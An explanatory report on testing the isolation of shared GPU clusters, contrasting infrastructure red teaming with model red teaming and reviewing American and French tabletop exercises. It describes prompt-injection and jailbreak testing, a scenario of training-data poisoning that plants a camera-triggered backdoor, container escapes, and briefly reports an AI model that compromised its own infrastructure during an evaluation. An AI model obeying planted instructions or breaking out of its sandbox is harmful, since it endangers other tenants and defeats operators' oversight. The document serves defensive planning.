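# Red-team and tabletop exercises for the compromise of shared AI infrastructure

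## Shared AI infrastructure and the two kinds of exercise

Shared AI infrastructure is the pool of GPU machines, storage and management software on which several customers or teams train and run AI models side by side. Each customer or team is a tenant, and the arrangement only works if no tenant can reach another's data, models or running programs. Organisations examine that separation, and their own readiness for the day it fails, with two main kinds of exercise. In a red-team test, an authorised team attacks the real systems. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through their response to a fictional attack. (Model red teaming, which means probing a model with inputs to find harmful outputs, is a different activity.)

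Many of these systems run on Kubernetes, open-source software that manages a group of machines, called nodes, as one cluster. According to the project's guide, *Multi-tenancy*, sharing a cluster saves money and simplifies administration, but Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant. An operator has to separate tenants by combining several features and configuring each one correctly.

### The path of one fine-tuning job

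Suppose a group of hospitals wants to fine-tune an open language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents, in this case the hospitals' discharge letters. Commercial services differ in detail, but the stages are much the same. Most of these stages are documented for Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the supercomputer's operators added Kubernetes, partly for research on medical records.

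**Upload.** The hospitals send their letters and a job request to the service's programming interface. Customers of a hosted service usually don't use Kubernetes directly, as AWS's *Tenant Isolation* points out, and the service often has its own access controls. So the tenants share a front end and a storage system, and the service's account checks and the storage permissions keep them separate. In Kubernetes a volume, the unit of disk space that a job uses, belongs to the whole cluster and can remain after the job that filled it ends. If tenants use the same class of storage and the operator has not set old volumes to be deleted automatically, another tenant could be given the disk that holds the letters.

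**Scheduling.** The request then goes to the control plane, which consists of a server that accepts instructions, a scheduler that picks a node with free GPUs, and a database that records the state of the cluster. All tenants may share these. They are separated by namespaces, which are named divisions of the cluster, and by rules on who may read or change the objects inside each namespace. The Kubernetes documentation describes these access rules as the most important isolation in the control plane, because a tenant who can edit other tenants' objects can also switch off every other protection those tenants have.

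**Image download.** The chosen node fetches a container image, which packages the training program with its libraries, from a registry. It may fetch the base model the same way. Isambard-AI's design for sensitive research gives the tenancy its own repository of approved images, but their base images come from public repositories. Images are shared deliberately to save everyone work, so what matters is who can change the images that everyone else downloads. The Kubernetes project's recommendations for shared clusters (2021) include software that lets jobs fetch only from trusted registries, but this doesn't protect jobs if someone has altered the contents of a trusted registry.

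**The GPU node.** The container starts, perhaps alongside other tenants' containers. They share the node's operating-system kernel, GPU driver and logs, and sometimes a GPU. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents (2026)*, a case study of a company's own GPU cluster, the shared GPU memory and host logs held proprietary code and request contexts from several departments at once. An operator can give each tenant whole GPUs or divide a GPU into hardware slices with separate memory and compute engines. Time-slicing, where workloads take turns on the whole GPU, is cheaper, but *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference (2026)* reserves it for cases where strict isolation is unnecessary. None of these methods protects tenants if a misconfigured scheduler assigns the wrong GPU, as Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes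 platforms* points out.

Isambard-AI's engineers found a gap in tenant isolation on the fast internal network that large jobs use to exchange data between nodes. Kubernetes network policies govern ordinary internet-protocol traffic, but they have no effect on the network's second mode, in which machines bypass the kernel and access each other's memory directly. Without changes, containers on one node would all have used the same network device with nothing to keep tenants apart. Reading the policies would not reveal this gap, so someone has to test for it by trying to send data from one tenant to another. Watson and colleagues fixed it by giving each isolated job its own network identifier, binding that identifier to a property that programs inside the container cannot change, and having the switches refuse traffic between identifiers. Partition keys serve the same purpose on clusters that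 use InfiniBand, a common fast network for GPU machines.

**The stored model.** The job writes the finished weights back to storage, where the boundary is again a set of permissions, plus the service credential (the key or token the job uses to prove its identity). If the hospitals then serve the model from shared GPUs, the questions about GPU memory apply again. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* tells operators to wipe the node's memory, erase its local drives and restore the firmware of every device to a known good state before the next tenant uses the node.

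### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

A container is a set of ordinary processes that share a kernel with other containers. This makes it lightweight and quick to start, but a flaw in the kernel, or in privileged software such as the GPU tooling, can expose the whole node. A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical machine, separates it from other VMs on that machine. A workload on separate hardware doesn't share a physical machine with other workloads.

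| Arrangement | What tenants still share | Reach of an attacker who escapes a container | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers of several tenants on one node | Kernel, GPU driver, control plane | The node and every tenant on it | Lowest; jobs pack tightly |
| One VM per tenant on a shared machine | Physical hardware and hypervisor | That tenant's VM, unless the hypervisor fails too | Some speed, more administration |
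| One node per tenant | Control plane, network, storage | That tenant's containers, plus whatever the node's credentials open | GPUs that sit idle between jobs |
| One cluster per tenant, on its own hardware | Little beyond the provider's network and staff access | That tenant's cluster | Highest, including cleaning between tenants |

The best recent evidence on how these choices hold up is *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), in which the research firm SemiAnalysis reports on its tests of 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers between April and July 2026. The firm considers it bad design to separate tenants on shared hardware with containers alone, because a single mistake exposes everyone. It considers relying on VMs alone less serious but still risky. At several providers, the firm's test program escaped its container and gained full control of the surrounding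 VM. The program got no further, but the testers did not try to break out of the VM, so the tests provide little evidence of how hard that would have been.

The extra barrier of a VM need not slow training much if the configuration is tuned. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development (2024)* compares VMs with bare metal (machines without a hypervisor) for IBM's Vela training cluster and reports a performance loss of generally under 5% in distributed training. *MaLV-OS (2025)*, a proposal for a new operating system for machine learning in the cloud, measured a larger slowdown. Training in a VM with direct GPU access took 13% longer on average, and the penalty grew with the number of GPUs. Part of the slowdown came from preparing data on the virtualised CPU. The two sets of workloads differ, and IBM had optimised its configuration, so neither number transfers directly to another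 cluster. NVIDIA concludes that bare metal isolates best and costs the most, and that VMs probably suit the majority of needs. Where tenants run untrusted code, AWS recommends strict network policies and a small VM or a substitute kernel around each group of containers.

Separate nodes protect tenants from each other less than they appear to, because each node runs an agent that receives instructions from the shared control plane and holds credentials for communicating with it. Kubernetes warns that a skilled attacker who escapes a container can use those credentials to move to other tenants' nodes. The remedy is to give each tenant its own control plane, which NVIDIA treats as mandatory wherever tenants can send commands directly to the cluster. Separate control planes do not separate the nodes, however, so an operator who wants both kinds of protection has to provide both.

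### Compromise of the cluster, the registry and the GPU node

A *cluster compromise* means that an attacker controls the control plane or holds a credential with broad rights to it. The attacker then needs no container escape, because they can use the control plane to start a program on any node. They can also read the keys and passwords stored in the cluster and remove the policies that separate tenants. The blast radius, meaning everything the attacker could reach, is every tenant in the cluster, even if each has its own nodes, and any outside system that the stored keys unlock.

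In a *registry compromise*, the attacker can alter the packages, images or models that machines download. The attacker's code then runs inside every job that downloads an altered item, with access to that job's data and credentials. The attack can affect multiple tenants even if the isolation between them is flawless, because each tenant downloads the code through its normal process. It works only if someone downloads the altered item. If the registry also stores private images or models, an attacker with only read access can steal them.

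A *GPU node compromise* is control of the host's operating system, the GPU driver or the contents of GPU memory. Full control of the host exposes the processes and files of every tenant on that machine, including model weights and training data in use. Control of GPU memory alone exposes only the data passing through it, which would still include the hospitals' letters. An attacker may also tamper with firmware and wait for the next tenant. To detect such tampering, NVIDIA recommends measured boot, in which a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts and a separate service compares the fingerprints with the expected values. This detects a machine that started with the wrong software, but it would miss a container escape after a clean start because the fingerprints would not change.

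One compromise often leads to another. A node's credentials may give an attacker access to the control plane, which controls all the nodes, and a poisoned image puts the attacker on every node that runs it. An exercise that begins with a compromised node, control plane or image should therefore test how far the attacker gets before anyone notices.

### Red-team tests, tabletops and functional exercises

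The *red team exercise* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the exercise as "a simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes" under real-world conditions. Besides looking for ways in, as a penetration test does, it examines whether the organisation can defend itself. On shared AI infrastructure, the attackers might start with an ordinary customer account and try to read the data of a test tenant. This is a dummy customer whose files carry markers, used so that nobody touches a real customer's data.

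NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes a tabletop exercise as a discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks participants about their roles, decisions and coordination. Nobody carries out an attack or deploys equipment. A functional exercise falls between a tabletop and a red-team exercise. Staff carry out their duties in a simulated working environment, where they revoke a credential, cut off a node or send the notification on a replica. *Exercise Planning and Conduct Support Services*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, allows three to four months for planning a tabletop and six to twelve for a functional exercise.

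Grance and colleagues reserve the word "test" for checking whether a system works, in conditions as close to normal operation as possible, and "exercise" for checking plans and the people who follow them. Red teaming does some of both, but only a test can show that a technical control works.

Network policy illustrates the difference. By default, Kubernetes lets all containers in a cluster communicate with one another. An operator can write a policy to keep tenants apart, but it has no effect unless the cluster's networking software supports such policies. In a tabletop, an engineer can truthfully say that the policy exists, and the discussion moves on without anyone checking whether it is enforced. In a functional exercise, staff might isolate a compromised tenant within minutes on a replica that has the right networking software, even though the production cluster lacks it. A red team with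 two test tenants on the production cluster would discover the problem by sending marked traffic from one to the other and seeing it arrive. After the operator installs supporting software, the team can repeat the test to check the repair.

A red team is poorly placed to determine who may shut down a cluster on which forty paying customers have jobs running, whether the legal team knows which of them to notify, or whether the on-call engineer knows whom to wake. In an afternoon, a tabletop exercise can show which of these questions staff can't answer, without risk to anyone's workload. It can establish that people know what to do, and a functional exercise also tests whether they can do it and how fast. When a red team's attack is blocked, the result shows only that a control withstood those attempts, from that starting point, in the configuration the cluster had that day.

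## How infrastructure red teaming differs from model red teaming

Suppose the fictional service that fine-tuned the hospitals' model also hosts it, along with the models of thirty other customers. Before taking on a bigger client, its managers hire two red teams.

The model team gets an API key and sends 1,000 adversarial prompts, inputs meant to make a model break its rules. The most important rule here is that the model must not repeat patients' details from the discharge letters it was trained on. Twelve replies break a rule, so the team reports a failure rate of 1.2%.

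The infrastructure red team opens an ordinary customer account, uploads some documents and starts a training job. From inside its container, it tries to read a marker in the files of a test tenant's model. After three weeks, the team reports whether it obtained the marker rather than a percentage.

| | Model red team | Infrastructure red team |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's replies and actions, with the filters around it | Control plane, registry, nodes, network and storage |
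| Starting position | A key to the programming interface | A customer account that can run jobs |
| Success criterion | A reply or action that breaks the written policy | The marker from the test tenant's model |
| Measure | Share of prompts that succeed, with an interval | Which boundaries failed, how far the team got, how soon staff noticed |
| Who must consent | The model's owner and whoever hosts it | The operator of the service and the owner of any hardware it rents |
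| What the test can damage | The testers' wellbeing; real accounts and data, if the model has live tools | Other customers' jobs and data, or the whole cluster |
| Who repairs the fault | Model developers, through training and filters | Platform and security engineers, through patches and configuration |

Model red teams need permission too. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper led from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security researchers. But prompting a model without tools mostly puts the tester at risk, because they may have to read disturbing replies all day, while a careless step on a shared node can stop the jobs of customers who didn't know about the test.

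Repairs also differ. If the infrastructure team reached the marker because someone set a storage permission too wide, an engineer narrows it and the team tries again to check the fix. Model flaws are rarely so simple to fix. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress. Some infrastructure flaws also lack a general repair, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The industry manages Spectre by patching specific known attacks and adding other layers of defence.

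### What zero failures in 1,000 prompts would mean

Suppose instead that the model team had found no failures at all. Let p be the chance that any one prompt succeeds. If the trials are independent and p is the same for each, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

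Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: with no failures in n trials, the bound is about 3/n. (With the twelve failures of the original story, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%.)

A failure rate of 0.3% can still be harmful if a single success yields a patient's letter, because an attacker can try more than once. By the same equation, someone who sends 1,000 prompts to a model with that failure rate has a 95% chance of at least one success.

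Adversarial prompts also fit the assumptions poorly. The bound applies only to the population from which the prompts were randomly drawn. Nobody has a list of all possible adversarial prompts, so a team uses the ones that it or its software came up with.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how much a model's score depends on the choice of attack prompts. In one test, attacker models wrote prompts to get past GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, safely refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%, with a 95% interval of 95.6% to 98.7%. OpenAI chose prompts intended to beat earlier models, so Sol's score doesn't mean that it helps with 94% of dangerous biology requests. Astra's interval accounts for chance in sampling prompts of this kind, but not for new kinds of attack. To see whether the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar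 attacker, OpenAI took half the prompts from a model that it had not used to generate training data.

The prompts are probably not independent either. If the team wrote its 1,000 prompts by rewording twenty basic tricks, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, it has effectively run only twenty trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 14%. Most real prompt sets probably fall in between.

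Some automated attackers are even further from random trials. GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attack system, uses each reply to adjust its next attempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). Because each prompt depends on earlier ones, the more useful number is the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts. The Astra card includes such a figure from Gray Swan, a firm that develops automated red-teaming tools. Gray Swan tested whether instructions planted in outside content could redirect the model towards harmful actions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results from 200-attempt campaigns for Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer can learn very little about which model is safer by comparing a 15-attempt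 figure with a 200-attempt figure.

The number of recorded failures also depends on how well the judge detects them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the typical automated setup as an attacker model, a judge model and a target model. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful replies at random, zero recorded failures in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.37% instead of 0.3%. If it misses an entire category of harm, the test gives no bound for that category. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) consider model judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Their account of Microsoft's AI red team, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, reports that the team has used human experts for content it could not otherwise assess.

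### Why a failed search for an attack path gives no bound

Suppose the infrastructure team logs 1,000 attempts in its three weeks without getting the marker. It would be a mistake to write "below 0.3%" in its report, because the team chose its attempts, probably starting with the most promising, and repeating most of them would usually give the same result. For example, the container either can read the neighbouring disk or it can't. The managers want to know whether there is a path that nobody tried, and blocked attempts on other paths are weak evidence about that.

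For example, if the engineers had not closed the gap on Isambard-AI's fast internal network, a team that probed only the ordinary network could have logged a thousand blocked connections while tenants could still reach each other over the fast one.

After a failed search, the team can still report which boundaries it tested, from what starting points, with how much inside knowledge and for how long. It can also report which attempts the operator's staff noticed. If the operator plants five flaws beforehand and the team finds four, that is some evidence that the search was thorough, but only for flaws like the planted ones.

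A successful attack on infrastructure is much easier to interpret than a harmful reply from a model. Reading the marker once proves that a path exists, which can be enough to justify a repair, and the team can usually repeat the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate by severity. After a harmful reply, the model team may not know why the prompt worked, which similar prompts would work or how often it would produce the reply again, so it needs many trials to learn how common the failure is. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

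### What published practice covers

The "red" in red teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice from there to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams on classified computer systems in the 1980s. The term now has a fairly settled meaning in cybersecurity, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its definition "fuzzier" for AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers and found significant open questions about what the term means. They accept that AI red teaming can be valuable but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

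Microsoft's team does work of both kinds, which may be part of the reason for the confusion. It started in 2018 with traditional security flaws and attacks on older machine-learning models. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, with a growing share of the work on harmful content. Four of the five case studies in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper concern a model's output:

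- a model that complied with illegal requests when they appeared as text in an image
- a language model that testers turned into an automated scammer able to hold a spoken conversation
- a chatbot's replies to users in distress
- gender stereotypes in generated pictures

The fifth case is an ordinary software flaw in a video-processing service that used generative AI. The service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could use a malicious video file to make the server contact internal systems, potentially gaining higher privileges. The red team found the flaw by examining the services behind the application, and the service's developers then updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Testing the model with prompts would probably have missed the flaw, because it was in the software that handled the file. None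 of the five cases tests isolation between tenants, but the cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's lessons, so they don't show how often Microsoft runs such tests.

Sinha and colleagues compare the two fields using an earlier systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage in which a team agrees its terms with the host, and none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Part of this difference comes from sorting the papers into two fields, and commercial red teams probably publish little of their work. Someone planning a test of a shared GPU cluster will still find more help in the cyber literature, including on how to write the rules of engagement, which set a test's scope and limits.

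Majumdar and colleagues propose "micro-level" red teaming for the model and "macro-level" red teaming for the system around it, in seven stages from inception to retirement. The macro level would include an attack on the cluster, but also asking whether a project needs AI at all, so an organisation could do a lot of macro-level work without testing whether one tenant can read another's files.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give much more detail about model tests than about infrastructure tests. The Astra card describes jailbreak testing (attempts to get around the model's safety training) by four private organisations. It estimates that one part of the automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under test. The card has two paragraphs on security controls, in which OpenAI says it has strengthened network isolation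 for higher-risk research and used continuous automated testing to harden its sandboxes, the restricted environments where models run code. These paragraphs don't give the number of tests, the attackers' starting position or any results, so an outsider can't judge how good the testing was.

The card also reports results from Sandbox Bench, which measures a model's skill as an attacker. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, including four of five runtimes and one of three proxies for outgoing traffic. Sol succeeded against one target. These scores don't show whether the machines on which OpenAI trains and serves Astra would withstand an attack by Astra.

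Anthropic also emphasizes the model. The abstract of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, agentic safety and alignment. Developers have a reason to say less about infrastructure, since a list of weak boundaries would help attackers. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds some details for this reason. Short public passages are therefore weak evidence of how much infrastructure testing a developer does, but customers still have to decide without the results.

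### Models that use tools

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers look for the weakest point, whether it is in the model or the software. A system can also be vulnerable because of how its parts interact, even if each part is secure by itself. In one of Microsoft's operations, the testers extracted private user data by combining planted instructions with an application's ability to run code. A team that tested only the model's replies, or only the conventional software, could easily have missed this attack.

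The argument is stronger for agents, which are models that can run commands and use other programs. An agent can itself attack the infrastructure it runs on, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when a model evaluation led to an infrastructure compromise. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI responded by pausing certain training for two weeks to strengthen both its infrastructure security (isolation, network controls and monitoring) and its alignment training.

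Those who want to keep the fields separate argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. According to Sinha and colleagues, some advocates of this view want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug-bounty programmes, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, similarly argues that traditional red teaming is inadequate for AI, which needs a broader set of techniques and skills.

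A more practical reason to keep the tests separate is that they require different permissions and skills. The hospitals can authorize an attack on their own model, but not on the node it shares with other customers. Permission to send prompts also doesn't include permission to try to escape the container. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting chemists or virologists about weapons risks and psychologists about harm to users. Those experts are unlikely to spot a service credential with excessive rights, and a Kubernetes specialist is unlikely to know whether a reply about a toxin is dangerous.

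A joint team is still possible. Sinha and colleagues want cyber red teams to add AI expertise, or AI teams to add security expertise, and both to work under written rules of engagement. A joint team can plan one campaign and get separate permission for each part. It should also report the results of each part separately, because combining them can be misleading.

Suppose the fictional service adds an agent that reads customers' documents and runs code. The model team finds that instructions hidden in a document make the agent run unwanted code in 3% of attempts. The infrastructure team finds that code in the agent's container can read the test tenant's model. The risk to other tenants can be much higher than 3%, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits a hundred documents has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Retraining the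 model to halve the rate to 1.5% would only raise the number of documents needed for the same chance to about two hundred.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output. The infrastructure team therefore starts inside the agent's container, as though the model had already failed, and finds out what the code can reach. If the code can reach only the files of the customer who submitted the document, the model team's 3% failure rate is still a problem for that customer. If it can reach the test tenant's model, the operator has to repair the boundary however low that rate is.

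## Two government tabletop exercises on compromised AI

Two governments have held tabletop exercises on attacks against AI systems, the United States in June and September 2024 and France in February 2025. They are useful precedents for a tabletop on shared AI infrastructure, but as their organisers describe them, they dealt mostly with companies that sell or use a compromised AI system and hardly at all with the machines that system runs on.

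### The American exercises and their playbook

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership in which CISA and companies plan together, led the discussion.

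According to CyberScoop (2024), the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense took part, as did Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) also lists the GPU maker Nvidia. It would be sensible to include the same kinds of participants in an exercise about an attack on shared infrastructure too. If someone took over a GPU cluster, the cloud operator would hold the logs, the model developer renting the machines would know which files mattered, and the GPU maker might have to repair a driver.

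CISA set the same main objectives for both American exercises, which it lists in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*:

- explore opportunities to share information about cyber incidents that involve an AI-enabled system
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages
- find weaknesses in the response plans, information sharing and resilience of industry and government
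- assess what government, industry and foreign partners can share, and what they need from each other

Three of the four objectives mention information sharing, and none mentions a technical control. A company could do well on them by calling the right people early, even if every customer on its cluster could read the other customers' files.

The scenario document that CISA published after the Reston exercise has three modules. WaterISAC, which collects and distributes security information for American water utilities, passed the document on to them in *AI Preparedness/Resilience*. Organisations that had not attended the exercise could therefore still try the scenario themselves.

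The September exercise concerned financial services and took place at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Its main purpose was to test a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents. The players came from AI companies and from critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations. A year later, CISA's page on the series offered only the Reston scenario for download, not the one used to test the draft.

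CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It guides companies that voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. A former official of the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command argued in CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration, but trust is key* that success would depend on trust.

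A shared cluster makes the problem of trust harder. Suppose the fictional service discovers that someone has used a stolen service credential to start programs in its cluster. Other operators could immediately use the technical signs of the attack to check their own clusters. But the service doesn't yet know whether the intruder read the hospitals' letters, and its contracts may limit what it can tell outsiders about its customers. If it waits to find out, the warning may reach the other operators a week too late.

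The service could send the technical signs at noon and the list of affected customers later. Its staff would need to agree beforehand who may release what.

It is unclear whether the playbook has helped in a real incident or whether CISA has revised it. In September 2025, eight months after publication, the agency's page on the exercises still described the playbook as forthcoming. The outdated page is weak evidence about how often people use the playbook, but it gives no sign that CISA regularly revises it.

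There is also little independent evidence about how well the players did. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from a typical hack, but that is an opinion about the problem, not a result of the exercise. Cisco has described its own part in the September session. On its page, CISA explains the purpose of the exercises at length but doesn't report which plans failed or how long decisions took.

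### One AI supplier, two attackers

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held its exercise on 11 February 2025, the last day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It worked with Campus Cyber, a centre that houses cybersecurity companies and public bodies. The after-action report, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), counts more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, 70 companies, and 50 facilitators and observers. (ANSSI has also given a figure of 250 participants, which probably adds the facilitators and observers to the players.)

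ANSSI organised the day because it thought AI experts and cybersecurity experts don't work together enough. It therefore mixed industry staff, AI specialists, security specialists and crisis managers in each room. Two facilitators led each discussion, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security.

ANSSI's briefing for facilitators, marked as not for the players, describes a fictional AI supplier and two of its customers. The supplier offers an open-source model for office work, which summarises mail and searches documents. It also sells proprietary models that customers can have adapted to specific tasks. The two customers are Novatrade Capital, a financial company, and Northgate, an airport that uses a model to analyse footage from its surveillance cameras.

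Before the exercise begins, a state-sponsored group breaks into the supplier and moves through its systems until it reaches the one where the supplier builds its models. There it poisons the training data by altering the examples from which a model learns. The resulting model contains a backdoor, so it works normally until a particular symbol appears on camera. The players don't know any of this at the start.

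The next incident is a data leak through the office assistant. Researchers have found and published a vulnerability in its open-source model, and CERT-FR, the French government's incident-response team, issues an alert. Opportunistic attackers with no connection to the state group use prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads, to take confidential information from several companies, including Novatrade. They target the assistant because it can reach sensitive data in Novatrade's ordinary business systems.

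**Finally, both attacks become public.** The stolen data appears online. At the airport, the state group shows its symbol to the cameras, the model behaves erratically, and a false alarm escalates into an evacuation. The storyline has time marks at 2:30, 4:00 and 5:00 p.m., so the players had to deal with the leak and the evacuation fairly quickly.

Using two unrelated attackers is clever because both trails lead to the same supplier, so players might naturally assume one intruder and one cause. If the supplier repairs the office assistant, the poisoned camera model is still in service, and a team that closed the incident at that point would leave the more dangerous attacker in place.

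One standard check for tampering, comparing the installed model with the supplier's original, would not detect the airport's problem. The two files would match, because the attacker had corrupted the training data before the supplier made the original. To find a clean version, the supplier would have to work out when the data changed and which models it had trained since.

It is less clear that the airport attack deserved so much of the afternoon. The next day, ANSSI wrote in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the most credible attacks on AI systems were still conventional ones, such as hijacking user or administrator accounts or exploiting flaws in software components. It described a similar poisoning attack, on the video surveillance of a secure warehouse, as particularly complex and requiring extensive preparation.

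By ANSSI's own ranking, a stolen administrator account at the supplier would have been a more likely crisis than a poisoned model. On a shared cluster it could also have been worse, because such an account may reach every tenant. ANSSI's choice was still reasonable, because the exercise was meant to get security teams talking to AI experts. Security teams already know how to discuss a stolen account, but they need the experts' help with a poisoned model.

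### What the French players discussed

Each inject came with guiding questions, eleven in all. The first ones, set before any harm was visible, were about how suppliers and customers could better share information about vulnerabilities, what would alert the organisation that someone was exploiting one, how it chooses a model or supplier, and how it judges that supplier's security.

The next questions concerned an attack in progress. Players had to say how they would trace it through past data and determine which data the AI system could reach. The latter is close to asking for a blast radius, though for one AI system rather than a stolen credential or a captured node. Players also had to name their first actions, such as opening an internal investigation or notifying the authorities, and explain how they would assess the effect on their most important customers if a model proved vulnerable.

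The later questions cover crisis strategy, the risks of using AI in security tools, and (for a second time) how monitoring should adapt after a confirmed attack. One is about which emergency measures would isolate the affected environment and how to handle the risk from outside resources. The last is about how to better protect models during training.

The question about isolation is the most useful of the eleven for a shared cluster, and its answer would change the most. If the airport disconnects its video analysis, it can post guards, and the burden falls on the airport. If the fictional service blocks its control plane's access to the nodes, it may interrupt the work of thirty customers whom nobody has attacked. The players would need to know whether the service can isolate one tenant without disrupting the rest, who may order a full shutdown, and how long the hospitals can manage without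 their model.

ANSSI treats the discussion as the main result. Its *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* groups the players' answers by question, and the after-action report condenses them into eight problems and a long list of recommendations, which bind neither the participants nor the organisers. The problems include the growing number of suppliers behind an AI system, the difficulty of auditing models, and the division of responsibility between AI sellers and buyers.

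ANSSI reports that participants recommended several measures for the infrastructure itself: dividing networks into segments to limit the spread of an intrusion, requiring multifactor authentication for access to AI systems and their most sensitive data, protecting model weights against theft and manipulation, and strictly isolating training environments from pre-production and production. The isolation is between stages of one organisation's work, so a GPU cloud could follow all of these recommendations and still let one customer's training job read files from another customer's job.

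Other recommendations help with a cluster compromise only under conditions the report doesn't discuss. Because retraining is expensive, participants suggested temporarily replacing a compromised model. That works only if the replacement was stored where the attacker couldn't change it, but an attacker who controls the cluster may be able to write to the storage that holds both models.

They also suggested keeping structured records of a model's reasoning, so investigators can trace the origin of abnormal behaviour. Such records might show when the airport's model started to go wrong, but to find out who altered the training data, the supplier needs logs of access to its storage, kept where the intruder can't delete them.

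The American participants who spoke to Axios wanted a different playbook for AI incidents, while ANSSI's report concludes that existing crisis arrangements apply fully to AI, provided that organisations add its peculiarities and bring in the teams that run the AI systems. For a compromised cluster, ANSSI's view seems closer to the truth, because revoking credentials, isolating nodes and rebuilding machines are ordinary security work. But someone must then decide whether the models that passed through the cluster can still be trusted, and that problem is peculiar to AI. ANSSI warns that doubt about the models may last a long time, since it is hard to find the root cause of a model's unexpected behaviour.

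As in the American case, outsiders cannot tell how well the participants would have coped. The after-action report does not record how many rooms suspected a second attacker, or how many would have disconnected the supplier and how quickly. Its findings are the organiser's summary of what people said, so they are good evidence of what 200 professionals considered important, but not of what they would do.

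### Clusters, registries, nodes and other tenants

CISA mentions none of the compromises that matter most on shared AI infrastructure in its stated objectives, and its term "AI-enabled system" could mean anything from a chatbot to a training cluster. The French briefing is detailed enough for a closer comparison.

| Element | Nearest thing in the French scenario | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster credential | An intruder moves through the supplier's systems to the one where it builds models | A stolen key or token, a control plane, a decision about which credentials to revoke |
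| Registry | Customers use a flawed open-source model and a poisoned proprietary one | An attacker who alters a package, image or model in the store from which machines download it |
| GPU node | Nothing | A container escape, a captured host, exposed GPU memory, a machine that needs cleaning before its next user |
| Harm to other tenants | Several customers of one supplier suffer | An attacker who gets from one customer's workload to another's |

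Of the compromises the exercise doesn't cover, a registry compromise is the most similar to its scenario. The airport receives a harmful model from a trusted supplier by the normal route, as a tenant would after a registry compromise, but the remedies differ. If someone had replaced a good model in the registry, the supplier could look up who downloaded the altered file, withdraw it and restore the original. Because the training data was poisoned instead, the supplier has no clean model to restore unless it kept an earlier one.

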